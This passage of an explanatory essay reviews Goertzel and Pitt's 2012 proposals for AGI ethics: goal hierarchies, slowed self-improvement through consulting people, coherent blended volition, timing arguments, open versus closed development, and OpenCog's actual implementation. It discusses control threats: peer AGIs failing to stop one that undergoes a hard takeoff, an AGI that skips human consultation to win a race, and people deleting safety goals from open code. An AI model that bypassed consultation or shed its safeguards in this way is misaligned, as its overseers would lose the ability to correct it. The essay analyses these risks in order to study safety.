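8. develop AGI and the theory of its ethics together, at a measured pace;
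9. develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

In the goal hierarchy, the AGI would derive its other goals from one or more top goals. Goertzel and Pitt thought this safer than copying human motivation, because people often abuse power when nobody is watching. They wanted to embed each top goal in a network of related concepts. If somebody deleted "help people", the AGI's ideas about kindness, harm and need might still lead it to help them. In 2002, however, Goertzel had argued that such connections would make a goal's meaning drift. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that the effect might depend largely on the AGI's design.

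Goertzel and Pitt would give the AGI a strong desire to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself, to keep self-improvement slow. This might catch many mistakes, but an AGI that waits for human advice could lose a race against one that doesn't. They also proposed a community of AGIs whose members could correct one that started to misbehave, but admitted that the others would be helpless if that one went through a hard takeoff.

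The top goals would come from people. By this time Goertzel had renamed CAV "coherent blended volition", because readers had taken it to mean a simple average. A blend is a new view in which each side recognises enough of its own. Goertzel and Pitt modelled the process on a method that had helped opponents in South Africa find a peaceful way out of apartheid by exploring possible futures together in detail. They thought people should do this blending with the help of better Internet tools, instead of leaving it to a program, as CEV would. They were right that people already know how to do some of this. But getting all of humanity to agree is much harder than getting a country's negotiators to, and whoever owns the first AGI could still ignore the result.

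Goertzel and Pitt advised hurrying because they reasoned that better computers and programming tools would make AGI development faster every year, so an early start would leave more time for ethics to keep up. Suppose AGI would take 20 years on the computers of 2012 but only 5 on those of 2032. Starting in 2012 would give researchers 20 years to study increasingly capable systems, while starting in 2032 would give them only 5, though AGI would arrive five years later. The early start is better if ethical theory needs working systems to study, as Goertzel believed, but if theorists can make progress without them, as Yudkowsky believed, it just leaves them five fewer years before AGI arrives. An impressive early system would also attract more money and competitors, which could shorten the 20 years.

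### Open or closed

Goertzel and Pitt preferred open-source development, though they said their reasons were intuitive and that there were arguments against it. They distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and thought a secret project might fall to a power-hungry member, a defector or an outside force. They also quoted the free-software maxim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," since anyone can inspect public code.

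The obvious danger is that terrorists or other malicious people could copy the code and turn it into a weapon. Goertzel and Pitt replied that much dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorists had made little use of it, apparently because few had the skills to turn it into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this lack of skills provided. It would probably protect much less against the misuse of AGI, since a capable AGI could supply the missing skills.

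The argument that many reviewers will find a program's flaws is strongest for ordinary bugs, such as crashes or wrong answers. A program with a badly chosen goal can run without errors for years, and reviewers can spot the problem only if they actually examine the program and know what a good goal looks like.

Open source also undermines some of the nine recommendations. A careful team can give OpenCog friendly top goals and a habit of consulting people, but anyone else can download the code and delete both. Goertzel and Pitt imagined one team building an AI Nanny while another rushed towards a Singularity, each with its own copy of the same software. A closed project can keep its safeguards as long as its owners want them and nobody steals the code. By 2012 the Singularity Institute, which had helped to found OpenCog, had come to prefer closed development.

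Goertzel and Pitt didn't see government control as a realistic alternative. They thought officials couldn't draw a clear line between AGI and useful narrow AI, and that a country that banned AGI would lose out to those that didn't. If some countries secretly broke a ban, the least careful developers might take the lead.

### What OpenCog's programmers built

Very little of this became working code. By Goertzel and Pitt's account, the part that ran in OpenCog in 2012 was an explicit system of goals. It controlled characters in a virtual world through OpenPsi's drives, such as the need for energy, certainty and company. But the team hadn't chosen these drives to make the characters friendly, and was still studying how the drives affected one another. OpenCog's memory and attention systems could in principle also have stored ethical knowledge. The team planned to have human players teach the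 characters ethics. Psynese, a way for one OpenCog mind to translate its thoughts for another, was "yet unimplemented".

SOMA, CAV and the Nanny seem never to have been built, though Goertzel thought programmers could build simple prototypes of SOMA and CAV with existing tools. GOLEM was still a sketch in the 2023 paper on Hyperon by Goertzel and colleagues. They wrote that nobody understood well how the goals of such a system would evolve, though Goertzel's intuition was that they would tend towards compassion. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) again looked for a way to let an AGI improve itself in unforeseen ways while keeping certain critical features. As the title suggests, he now considered controlled change in an AGI's goals as well as strict stability.
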